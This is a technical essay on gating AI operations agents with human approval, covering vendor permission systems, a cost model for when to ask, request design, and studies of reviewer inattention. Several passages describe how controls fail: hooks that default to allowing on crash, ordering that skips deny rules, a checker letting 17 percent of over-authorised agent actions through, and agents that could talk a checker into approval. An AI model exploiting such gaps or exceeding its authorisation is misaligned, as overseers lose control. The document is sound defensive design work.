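At Google, AI Operator investigates and proposes repairs, and a separate execution service called Actus carries them out. Actus gives the agent a list of available repairs, such as diverting traffic or increasing capacity. When the agent requests one, Actus fills in the parameters to produce a concrete plan, does the dry run and the other checks, carries out the plan, and monitors the infrastructure to see whether the repair worked. The agent can't run its own script to make the change. It also can't create a second group unless that is on the list, so most other ways of reaching 36 instances are blocked.

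In Google's system, "set checkout to 36" would become a request for more capacity, and the dry run should show 24 new instances. Actus would then either add them or, if the risk score was high, refer the decision to an engineer. The score could in principle be higher for 36 than for 18, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say that it is. They also don't describe a way for the engineers who run a service to require approval for 25 new instances but not for 24.

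The separation lets Google replace the model without weakening the checks. But a fault in Actus could let bad changes through or block good ones for every agent that relies on it.

### AWS's directed actions

According to AWS, AWS DevOps Agent could originally open tickets and support cases but not change a customer's resources. On 25 August 2026, AWS's *What's new* (2026) announced "directed actions", which are off by default and let the agent make changes an operator asks for.

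A customer who turns on actions for AWS's DevOps Agent gives it a role that limits what it can ever do. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made policy for that role, permits everything outside nine services that mostly manage identities and accounts. It also permits a few harmless operations within those nine, and it contains no numerical conditions.

When an operator approves a change, AWS gives the agent temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources, not everything the role permits. AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and the credentials can't include anything else. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) asked the agent to restore a missing firewall rule. The role permitted this, but the operation wasn't on the list, so the agent couldn't do it. In a second test,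 the agent added a missing network route after approval.

The agent also refuses three kinds of operation even if the role permits them and the operator approves them:

- deleting resources, which operators have to do with their own credentials
- changing the permission boundaries that restrict the agent
- passing a role to another service, for example by launching a virtual machine with a role attached, because the agent could then act indirectly through that service

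The ban on deletion would stop an agent from deleting and recreating the checkout service. The ban on passing roles would make it harder to build a second group of instances.

None of these controls depends on the number in the request, so if scaling is on AWS's list, "set checkout to 36" would go to the operator like any other change. Setting the count to 0 isn't formally a deletion, so the agent's own rules might not prevent it. The customer can add a hard limit by rewriting the role's policy, because an operation the role forbids fails even after approval. For a scaling group, the policy could cap the maximum at 40. The policy could not let the agent make changes between 8 and 24 on its own, because every change still needs approval.

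By December 2026, AWS had renamed the product AWS Ops Agent. AWS's *Document history* (2026) shows that the agent can now run a repair plan one stage at a time. AWS says customers choose which actions to permit for each account and each tool, and nothing runs until they approve it.

AWS also announced a separate service that month, AWS Greenlight, which might suit a numeric range better. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* explains that an organisation writes its rules in ordinary language. Greenlight translates them into mathematical form and uses logical proof to check that the agent's actions comply. A rule such as "Keep checkout between 8 and 24 instances" seems suitable, though a proof that the agent obeyed it wouldn't show whether the agent had switched to larger machines, which the rule doesn't mention.

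### Azure's rules and hooks

Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes the allow, ask and deny rules for Azure SRE Agent, the operations agent for Microsoft's cloud. The rules match the name of a tool and, for tools that run commands, the text of the command. They can't compare numbers, so an operator would need 17 rules to allow replica counts from 8 to 24, one for each count. An asterisk stands for any text, so a rule ending in "replicas=2*" would match 20 to 29, but also 2 and 200.

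An ask rule for scaling commands would require approval for a request for 36 only in the agent's review mode, because its autonomous mode approves such requests automatically. Deny rules override allow rules, which override ask rules, and any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation. An engineer who allowed all scaling commands during an incident would therefore let requests for both 36 and 400 through.

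Hooks are more flexible. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, a hook can run a script just before a tool call and give it the tool's name and inputs. Microsoft's sample script searches the command for dangerous text. Another script could extract the number 36, compare it with the limits and return "ask", which pauses the agent even in autonomous mode. Operators can set a numeric range this way, but they have to write the code for it.

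If the hook script crashes, the tool call goes ahead by default, so Microsoft advises changing the setting to "block" for checks that matter for security. The hook never runs if the operator forgets to name the tools it covers. A hook set up only for the main agent also doesn't check calls made by agents that the main agent starts.

Sometimes the script's input doesn't include the number of instances. In one of Microsoft's examples, a command applies a configuration file but gives only the file's name, so the script would have to refuse all such commands or ask about each one. The Kubernetes admission check doesn't have this problem, because the request it receives contains the file's settings.

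Returning "allow" is also risky because it overrides the access rules, even those that would deny the action. If the agent typed a terminal command that set checkout to 18 and then deleted another service, a script that checked only the number would approve both. For counts inside the range, returning "no objection" is safer because the other rules still apply.

Hooks run in a fixed order, and the first one to return "ask" or "deny" ends the sequence. Suppose one hook returns "ask" for every scaling change and a later one returns "deny" for counts above 40. If the agent proposes 60 and an engineer approves it, the second hook never runs. The shop's engineers should therefore put all four limits in one script and check the hard limits first.

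## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

A gateway or a script can hold any request until a person approves it, so the shop's engineers have to decide which requests are worth holding. Each held request interrupts an engineer, and the fault the agent was trying to fix continues until the engineer replies. The interruption and delay are justified only if the engineer is likely enough to stop a serious mistake.

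### When asking pays

Suppose the checkout service is slow and losing sales, and the agent proposes a repair. Whether it should ask first depends on eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposal is wrong | 0.05 |
| L | Loss if a wrong proposal runs | Differs from change to change |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong proposal | 0.6 |
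| f | Chance that the reviewer refuses a right one | 0.05 |
| G | Loss from refusing a right proposal | $10,000 |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time | $50 |
| w | Cost of delay | $300 a minute |
| T | Time until the reviewer replies | 8 minutes |

If the agent acts without asking, the average loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer still misses some wrong proposals, which costs p × (1 − d) × L on average, and refuses some right ones, which costs (1 − p) × f × G. The shop also pays c + w × T for every request. Asking is therefore cheaper when

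p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × G + c + w × T < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × G + c + w × T.

In the example, wrongly refused repairs cost an average of 0.95 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $475 per request, the reviewer's time costs $50, and eight minutes of delay cost $2,400, for a total of $2,925. The reviewer prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percent, of L, so asking saves money when L is more than $2,925 ÷ 0.03 = $97,500. The existing fault would take almost five and a half hours to cost that much.

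| What changes | Asking pays when L exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $97,500 |
| The reviewer replies in one minute | $27,500 |
| The reviewer catches only 20 percent of wrong proposals | $292,500 |
| The agent is wrong 1 percent of the time | About $491,000 |
| The agent is wrong half the time | $9,000 |

The rule slightly overstates the cost of asking for approval because it includes a cost for delay even when the proposal is wrong and waiting does no harm. Correcting this would lower the $97,500 figure to $93,500.

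Review helps here only because refusing a good repair does much less harm than running a bad one. The reviewer stops a wrong proposal in 3 percent of cases and a right one in 4.75 percent. If both mistakes were equally harmful, review would make results worse, even with instant, free replies. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar result for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. Leaving aside the computing time saved by stopping early, the agent should hand over when the helper's chance of success exceeds its own by more than the cost of handing over divided by L. An agent that is 95 percent likely to succeed should therefore never hand over to a helper that succeeds 90 percent of the time, however large L is.

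The same comparison explains the hard limits. Refusing a proposal without asking costs (1 − p) × G on average, which is $9,500 for an ordinary repair. But suppose the agent proposes three checkout instances, the proposal is 99 percent likely to be wrong, and L is $100,000. With a reviewer who misses 40 percent of errors, the average loss would be $39,600, compared with $100 for refusing without asking.

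Researchers studied this choice long before language models existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used LookOut, a program for scheduling meetings, to illustrate ways of combining automation with a user's direct control. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), early systems of this kind compared the expected benefit of acting, asking and doing nothing.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the agent asks when its chance of being right is below 1 − c ÷ L. This assumes that the reviewer is always right and that waiting costs nothing. With L at $97,500 and c at $50, the agent would have to ask unless it was at least 99.95 percent certain. The full rule breaks even at 95 percent, so leaving out delay and reviewers' mistakes would produce far too many requests.

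### Estimating the inputs

The agent's own estimate of p is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. In 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and test condition, the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was.

The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. When the researchers told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini acted about half the time at 53 percent accuracy, while GPT-5-nano needed 91 percent to act as often. These models are no longer the newest, but such a large difference within one family is a good reason to test an agent before relying on its judgement about when to ask a person.

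Fine-tuning improved a small Qwen model's arithmetic but not its estimates of p, the accuracy figure. When given p, the model made the cheaper choice almost every time. Without it, the model made up its own figure and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time. The shop should therefore estimate p from the agent's record on similar changes and apply the rule outside the agent.

That record has a gap if nobody checks the changes that the agent makes alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns whether an answer was right only by sending it to an expert. If the system overestimates its accuracy early on, it stops sending answers for review and never gets the evidence to correct the estimate. The paper's method uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews come in, so the system sends more answers to the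 expert at first. An operations agent gets some evidence without expert review, because a bad enough change sets off an alert. But a change that only removes the safety margin may go unnoticed, so engineers should also check a random sample of the agent's unreviewed changes.

L is harder to estimate than p because a rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose that 99 out of 100 wrong changes cost $1,000 each and the hundredth costs $10 million. The average is $100,990, so asking for approval is barely worth the cost. If the disaster happened once in 200 wrong changes instead, the average would be about $51,000 and the agent should act without asking. Few companies have enough history to tell these two rates apart.

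*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a second test for agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is below a limit and the chance of a loss above that limit is small enough. In the example, a proposal has a 0.05 × 0.01 chance of causing the disaster, or one in 2,000. Engineers who accept at most one in 10,000 would require approval whatever the expected loss. The one-in-2,000 figure is also a guess, so it's safer to make the disaster impossible where possible, for example by setting a minimum instance count.

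Delay costs most during an outage, so that is when the rule most favours letting the agent act without approval. If the checkout service failed completely and each minute cost $3,000, asking for approval would be worthwhile only if L exceeded $817,500. But an agent is also more likely to be wrong in an unfamiliar situation. If it were wrong 30 percent of the time, that threshold would fall to about $136,000. If an engineer already working on the outage could also reply in one minute, it would fall further, to about $19,000. Google's practice of requiring approval in abnormal conditions therefore makes most sense when someone is ready to answer.

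Waiting also does less harm if the agent has other useful work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask a person, or continue with other work. An agent with other work can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it works. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The checkout agent could withdraw a request for more than 24 instances if it finds that the load comes from a bug.

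The value of d depends on who reviews the change. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports that formal approval by people outside the team, such as a change advisory board, slows delivery, and finds no evidence that it is associated with fewer failed changes. This suggests a low d and a high T for such reviewers, but it is weaker evidence about an on-call engineer who knows the checkout service.

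### Removing and adding instances

Scaling in and scaling out need different thresholds mainly because the cost of delay differs. Suppose the agent wants to remove four instances it considers unnecessary. The shop pays 80 cents an hour for them while the agent waits for approval. If the reviewer wrongly refuses, keeping them costs $6.40 over an eight-hour night. The right side of the rule is about $50, nearly all of it the reviewer's time, so asking for approval is worthwhile when L exceeds about $1,680.

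A slow checkout that loses $300 a minute will lose $1,680 in less than six minutes. A replacement instance takes four minutes to start, so an engineer would have to notice a bad removal in less than two minutes to keep the loss below that amount. A cut from 12 instances to 8 at night does little harm even if it is a mistake, so the agent can make it alone. A cut from 23 to 14 at the evening peak would lose sales immediately, so it should go to a person. A minimum instance count that rises with demand would allow the first cut and send the second for approval.

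Adding instances within the range always costs less than asking a person to approve it. Even if the shop ran 24 instances all night instead of 8, it would waste $26, which is less than the cost of one review.

Above 24 instances, L rises sharply because the database runs out of connections. A mistake is also more likely, because an agent that proposes 30 instances may well have overlooked the database. If half of such proposals are wrong, asking is worthwhile when L exceeds $9,000, the cost of half an hour of slow checkout. A ceiling based on the database is therefore a better approval threshold than a limit on how many instances the agent may add at once.

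Whether a change adds or removes instances is only a rough guide to its urgency. If the agent proposes extra instances the day before a sale, waiting costs nothing, so the value of L above which asking is worthwhile falls from $97,500 to $17,500. But a removal is urgent if 24 instances are running when a reporting job leaves the database with room for only 19. Engineers who expect this could approve that removal in advance, if 19 instances can carry the load.

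### What reviewers have time for

The rule treats each request separately, but the same people have to review them all. Suppose the company's agents propose 200 changes a day across all its services. Each review takes an engineer half an hour, including the time to get back to other work, and costs $50 at $100 an hour.

| Ask when L exceeds | Requests a day | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 200 | 100 hours |
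| $1,680 | 70 | 35 hours |
| $27,500 | 20 | 10 hours |
| $97,500 | 6 | 3 hours |
| $292,500 | 2 | 1 hour |

With one-minute replies, the rule gives a threshold of $27,500, which produces 20 requests and ten hours of work. One engineer on an eight-hour shift can't do that much, so replies would slow down and the threshold should rise. The company has to choose the threshold and the number of reviewers together.

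If there is time for only ten reviews a day, the engineers can raise c above $50 until only ten requests a day still need approval. If that happens at a threshold of $60,000 and replies take one minute, c is $1,025. The extra $975 reflects the other reviews the engineer would no longer have time for.

Daily totals also don't show when requests arrive close together. If three arrive at once during an outage and each takes eight minutes to review, the third waits 24 minutes for an answer. Asking about the third is worthwhile only when L exceeds $257,500. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the threshold therefore depends on how many requests are already waiting and how much congestion another is likely to cause. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions. Accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert could answer each question before the next arrived, but it mattered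 a lot when the expert was slower. The model assumes that experts are always right, which makes asking look better than it would be with real reviewers.

A heavy workload can also lower d. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose accuracy improves briefly as they warm up and then falls as they tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 90 percent, rises to 100 and then declines towards 70. The researchers chose these curves to fit psychological research and did not measure them on people reviewing agents' work, so the percentages are only illustrative. But they show how an unnecessary request early in the day can make a reviewer more likely to miss a mistake later.

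The order of replies matters when several agents share a reviewer. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks each task on its own is always best, because the right order depends on everything that is waiting. Their method considers how much the tasks in each pair would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible and 18 to 31 percent below that of three common rules for when to ask. For a small company, it may be enough to start with the request that has the highest cost of delay.

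Wang and colleagues also describe OpenTable's customer-service agents, whose thresholds for passing a case to a person can change when staff are short. This is sensible when the extra cases would only wait in a queue. An operations agent that did this would have the same weakness in a large outage as Dai and colleagues' program, which also asks engineers less often when they are busy.

Grouping related changes into one request also saves time. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of 15 production systems with approval prompts require approval for individual commands or calls. If a repair needs five commands, a single request for the whole plan interrupts the engineer once instead of five times. The engineer also sees the combined effect, but may miss a bad step in a long plan.

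### Sorting by kind of action

Most products decide whether to ask for approval based on the kind of action rather than an estimate of the loss it could cause. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts an agent's tools into those that read information, those that create or change something, and those that delete. By default, an agent needs approval to create, change or delete something, but not to read. Administrators can change this default for each tool.

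These classes are easy to apply because nobody has to estimate p or L. But like an approval mode, they don't depend on the size of the change. If an administrator allows the scaling tool to run without approval, a change from 12 instances to 0 doesn't need approval, and neither does one from 12 to 13.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* sorts actions by their consequences instead. Low-risk actions have well-tested ways to undo them. High-risk actions have lasting side effects or alter what the system relies on to work correctly, such as a database's structure. Each organisation has to decide for itself where the boundary lies. According to the survey, adding or removing copies of a service can affect whether data stays consistent between them. Scaling the checkout instances could therefore be low-risk while scaling the database behind them is not.

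The survey also suggests a risk score that is a weighted sum of a change's possible impact, its novelty and the share of it that tests don't cover. A familiar, well-tested change can get a low score even if it affects the whole system. The command that removed too many servers at Amazon S3 came from an established playbook, so it would have had a low novelty score. The survey partly guards against this by requiring every change to pass separate policy and safety checks, whatever its score.

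*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including purchases. Taken literally, this would require a $5 purchase to go through a review that costs $50. The guide also recommends approval for expensive actions. The two criteria would work better together, so that the agent could make irreversible purchases without approval within a small spending allowance.

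AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, performs medium-risk actions but notifies an operator, and asks for approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in which the agent acts and a person reviews the result afterwards.

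The decision rule can show when notification is enough. Let r be the share of the loss that an engineer can still prevent by undoing a bad change after the notification. Notifying someone costs c but causes no delay, so it is better than acting silently when p × d × r × L > c. Asking first is better than notifying when

p × d × (1 − r) × L > (1 − p) × f × G + w × T.

This assumes the engineer doesn't undo good changes by mistake. The values from the slow checkout give the following results for the three tiers.

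| Loss that undoing can prevent | Act alone | Act and notify | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L up to $97,500 | Never | Above $97,500 |
| Half | Up to about $3,300 | $3,300 to $192,000 | Above $192,000 |
| Nine-tenths | Up to about $1,900 | $1,900 to $958,000 | Above $958,000 |

Notification is therefore most useful for changes that an engineer can quickly reverse, and it doesn't help with a deletion that has no backup. The sooner somebody reads the message, the more damage they can prevent by undoing the change. At 3 a.m., even a reversible change may do all its damage before anyone sees the notification.

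*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that very broad categories of actions block safe ones, while very detailed categories are a burden to maintain. In the pattern it describes, any action that is neither forbidden nor on an approved list goes to a person for approval, including actions nobody has classified.

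## What makes an approval worth having

An approval protects the service only if an authorised person gives it for one exact change, with the information needed to judge that change, and the information is still true when the change takes effect. Otherwise the approval interrupts people and delays the change with little benefit.

### What the request should show

Suppose a sale has raised the checkout service's load from 700 requests per second to 2,000. The agent has gone from 12 instances to 24 without asking, and it proposes 30. A poor request would read, "The agent wants to set checkout to 30. Approve or deny?" A busy engineer would probably approve it, because more capacity sounds harmless during a sale. The new instances would then use up the database's connections.

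A good request would contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Set checkout from 24 instances to 30 |
| Present load | 2,000 requests per second, steady for ten minutes |
| Reason | 24 instances can carry this load, but if a zone failed, the remaining 16 could carry only 1,600 |
| Dry run | Starts six instances, two in each zone, and removes none |
| Problem | At 20 connections each, 30 instances need 600, and the database has room for 480. An engineer has to cut each instance to 16 connections first |
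| If refused | The service stays at 24 |
| How to undo it | Return to 24 instances, then restore 20 connections each |
| Valid | Once, within 15 minutes, while load is above 1,600 |

The engineer now has to judge whether an instance with only 16 connections can still handle 100 requests per second. The order of the rollback steps also matters, because restoring 20 connections per instance while 30 instances are running would overload the database.

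The figures should come straight from the load balancer and the database, because an agent that has misread the load will also describe it wrongly, perhaps persuasively. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an automatic mode in which a second model checks risky actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker never sees the agent's own messages, because the agent could talk it into a bad decision.

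Poor approval requests cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of request and judged 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a rule the user had set. In one example, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

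| What the request showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and arranging the facts had no effect when the violation depended on several earlier steps. The link between 30 instances and 600 connections is much shorter, so one line should explain it.

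Reviewers also need a way to say what they are refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends giving them separate answers to deny one action and to rule out a whole approach. If an engineer refuses a request for 30 instances because the database is full, the agent shouldn't ask for 29 a minute later.

### Tying an approval to one change

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't show what Alice approved. In the paper's design, each approval is a record that contains a digital fingerprint of the exact item, the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the rules in force. Only one component has the credentials to carry out the action, and it first checks the action against the record. If the agent alters the item after the approval, the fingerprints no longer match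 and the component does not carry out the action. The reviewer can also edit a proposal, and the record then covers the edited version, so if an engineer changes a proposed value from 30 to 28, the agent can set only 28.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing such records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that the records are feasible, but not how well the design would work in a live system.

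When a new action doesn't exactly match an earlier approval, something has to judge whether the approval covers it, and that judgment is easy to get wrong. Anthropic tested Claude Code's automated checker on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised, and the checker let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission.

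An approval should also work only once. Otherwise the agent could use last week's approval to set 30 instances again after the engineers had restored 20 connections each. AWS has a sample rule for this, written in its Dogwood language, that covers money transfers. In the sample, looking up an account balance stands in for the approval. The gateway permits a transfer only if an approval was completed within the last hour and no transfer has been completed since, so each transfer needs a new approval.

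To use this rule for scaling, the shop's engineers would need an approval tool that contacts a person and returns the answer. The rule would have to check that the answer was yes, because Dogwood would record a "no" as a completed call too. The rule would also have to compare the approved count with the requested one, or an approval for 30 would let the agent set 40. Another AWS sample makes this kind of comparison and allows transfers only to an account that an earlier call returned.

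Two requests sent at the same moment could both get through on a single approval, as they could with AWS's sample cool-down. This does no harm if the approval is for a final count, since setting checkout to 30 twice still gives 30. But an approval to add six instances, if used twice, would take the service from 24 to 36.

### When demand changes before the approval

An approval can match the request exactly and still be wrong by the time the change runs. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes giving each approved change a signed certificate that is valid for a limited time. Just before acting, a component called a broker checks the certificate and compares the live state of the system with the evidence behind the approval. It refuses to act if the state and the evidence differ by more than a set margin, if the rules have changed, or if someone has revoked outstanding approvals,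 as engineers might do at the start of a large outage.

The margin should depend on what would change the reviewer's answer. Running 30 instances of the checkout service makes sense when load is between 1,600 and 2,000 requests per second. Below that range, 24 instances are enough to survive the loss of a zone, and above it even 30 are not. Suppose the engineer reduces the connections to 16 per instance and approves the request 12 minutes after the agent sent it.

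| Load at that moment | Instances needed to survive losing a zone | What the enforcement point should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 23 | Cancel the change, because 24 are enough |
| 2,000 | 30 | Set 30 |
| 2,300 | 35 | Set 30 and ask about five more |

In the last case, the load has moved outside the expected range, but cancelling would leave 24 instances with almost no spare capacity. This is why the sample request sets only a lower limit on load.

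Removals are dangerous when demand rises before they are carried out. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the load is 900 requests per second and 23 instances are running. The agent proposes cutting them to 14, which is enough to carry that load even if a zone fails. Removing nine instances exceeds the cap of four an hour, so the proposal goes to an engineer. At 11:10, a late promotion raises the load to 1,500 requests per second, but 14 instances can carry only 1,400. The engineer approves the proposal at 11:12. It was correct when the agent sent it, but carrying it out now would cause requests to fail. A recheck before the removal would stop it, because the service now needs all 23 instances.

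The approval still needs an expiry time, because a recheck covers only what the engineers thought to measure. It wouldn't detect, for example, that a colleague had since started work on the database. The time limit should run from when the system measured the load. If it ran from when the engineer clicked "approve", they could approve a request whose figures were already 40 minutes old.

### When nobody answers

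If the 15 minutes pass without a reply, the enforcement point should treat the request as refused and withdraw it, so that nobody can approve it from their inbox the next morning. A change that is safe enough to go ahead unless somebody objects belongs in the pre-approved range, where it doesn't have to wait.

When the agent wants to remove capacity, doing nothing is nearly always acceptable. When it wants to add capacity, it can take the part of the step that needs no approval, as it has already done here by scaling to 24. The service can now handle the sale traffic and lacks only protection against a zone failure.

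Calling someone else becomes urgent if demand grows again. If the load rose by 50 requests per second every minute, it would reach the capacity of 24 instances in eight minutes. New instances take four minutes to start, so an engineer would have to change the database connections and approve the request within the first four minutes. The system should therefore call a second engineer after a minute or two, well before the request expires. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends that approval requests include a plan for when nobody replies, although it notes that its source is a single practitioner's article.

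Claude Code ends the process if its checker keeps blocking actions and there is no user to ask. This is reasonable for a coding task that someone can restart later. But an operations agent that stops halfway through a repair might already have sent the checkout service more traffic than the service can handle. An agent should therefore get any approval its plan depends on before it takes the first step.

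### How often reviewers catch bad requests

These mechanisms are of little use if the engineer doesn't read the request. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, defines automation bias in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. Psychologists were studying misplaced reliance on automation by the 1990s. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2010 field experiment in which people tended to accept consent dialogs without much thought if they looked like familiar boilerplate. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), summarises earlier research that found people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as an engineer usually is during an outage.

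Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

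The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer on call. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because its automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Reviewers did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6 percent of those seven. Most of them stopped the assistant from announcing the user's trip publicly, but only 12 percent stopped it from making an unrequested call to the airport. Reviewers easily let through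 actions that look helpful, and they might do the same with extra checkout instances during a sale.

| Reviewers | How common bad actions were | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, consequence shown | Half | 75.8% |

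The tasks differed in many ways, but people probably check requests more carefully when bad ones are common. Bad requests are rare in production, so the lowest figure may be the most realistic for routine prompts. If the checkout engineer caught 13.6 percent of wrong proposals instead of 60 percent, asking for approval before repairing the slow checkout would be worthwhile only when a mistake could cost more than about $430,000, up from $97,500.

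Sending fewer requests should help, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers will take more care. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day can be safer than one that sends 500, because the reviewer will read all five. In Yan's study, however, another group set rules in advance and received about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among the people who saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, and the sessions were probably too short to cause much fatigue.

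Knowing about the risks may not help much either. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who knew of none. Developers who carefully reviewed the agents' code were about as likely as others to approve actions without close review. However, those who compared the old and new versions of code line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings this way. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check, which is also a reason to write "from 24 instances to 30" in a request.

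### Good proposals or inattentive reviewers

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. If 3 percent of the requests were bad, users who refused exactly those would have this rate, but so could users who clicked without reading and refused a few by accident.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

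The shop's engineers can tell the two explanations apart by planting requests known to be bad and counting how many the reviewers refuse. They could add ten to a month's real requests, for example a proposal for 28 instances that needs 560 database connections. The enforcement point would prevent all ten from running, just as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment never ran. If a reviewer who approves 97 percent of real requests refuses eight of the ten, most of the real proposals are probably good. If the reviewer refuses only one, the high approval rate is very weak evidence that the real proposals are good.

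Ten tests are too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60 percent of mistakes from one who catches 80. Some of the planted requests should be valid, because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The engineers should know that tests happen, and nobody should plant one during an outage.

Other signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time. A fall could mean that reviewers have stopped reading or that the agent has improved, and planted requests would show which. Very fast answers are stronger evidence that reviewers aren't reading. The volunteers who saw the full facts in Hossain and colleagues' study took about half a minute, so an engineer who approves the request for 30 instances in three seconds has probably not read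 it.

All of this requires a record of requests and answers, but only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. The tests matter more if the company uses approval records to decide how much freedom an agent gets, because careless approvals would then count in the agent's favour.

### When a second approver helps

If two engineers judge independently and each catches 60 percent of wrong proposals, both miss only 16 percent, so requiring both approvals catches 84 percent. It also raises the share of good proposals refused from 5 percent to nearly 10, and every change waits for the slower engineer. The benefit shrinks if the second engineer approves because the first one did, or if both rely on the same wrong figure.

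A second approver is most useful when the two approvers know different things. An engineer who knows the checkout software can judge whether an instance works with 16 connections, and a database administrator can judge whether the database can handle 30 instances. Two approvers also make sense for changes that nobody can undo, where one stolen account or careless click could do permanent damage.

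Adding an automated check can help more than adding a second person. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 143 dangerous commands, and with the automated checker they would have caught 943.

The enforcement point also has to confirm that two required approvals come from different people. Dogwood can require two approvals, but according to AWS it counts events rather than distinct callers, so one engineer could satisfy the rule by approving twice. He and Yu's design avoids this by collecting separate signatures from operators. Letting either of two engineers approve shortens the wait but doesn't add a second check.

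### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

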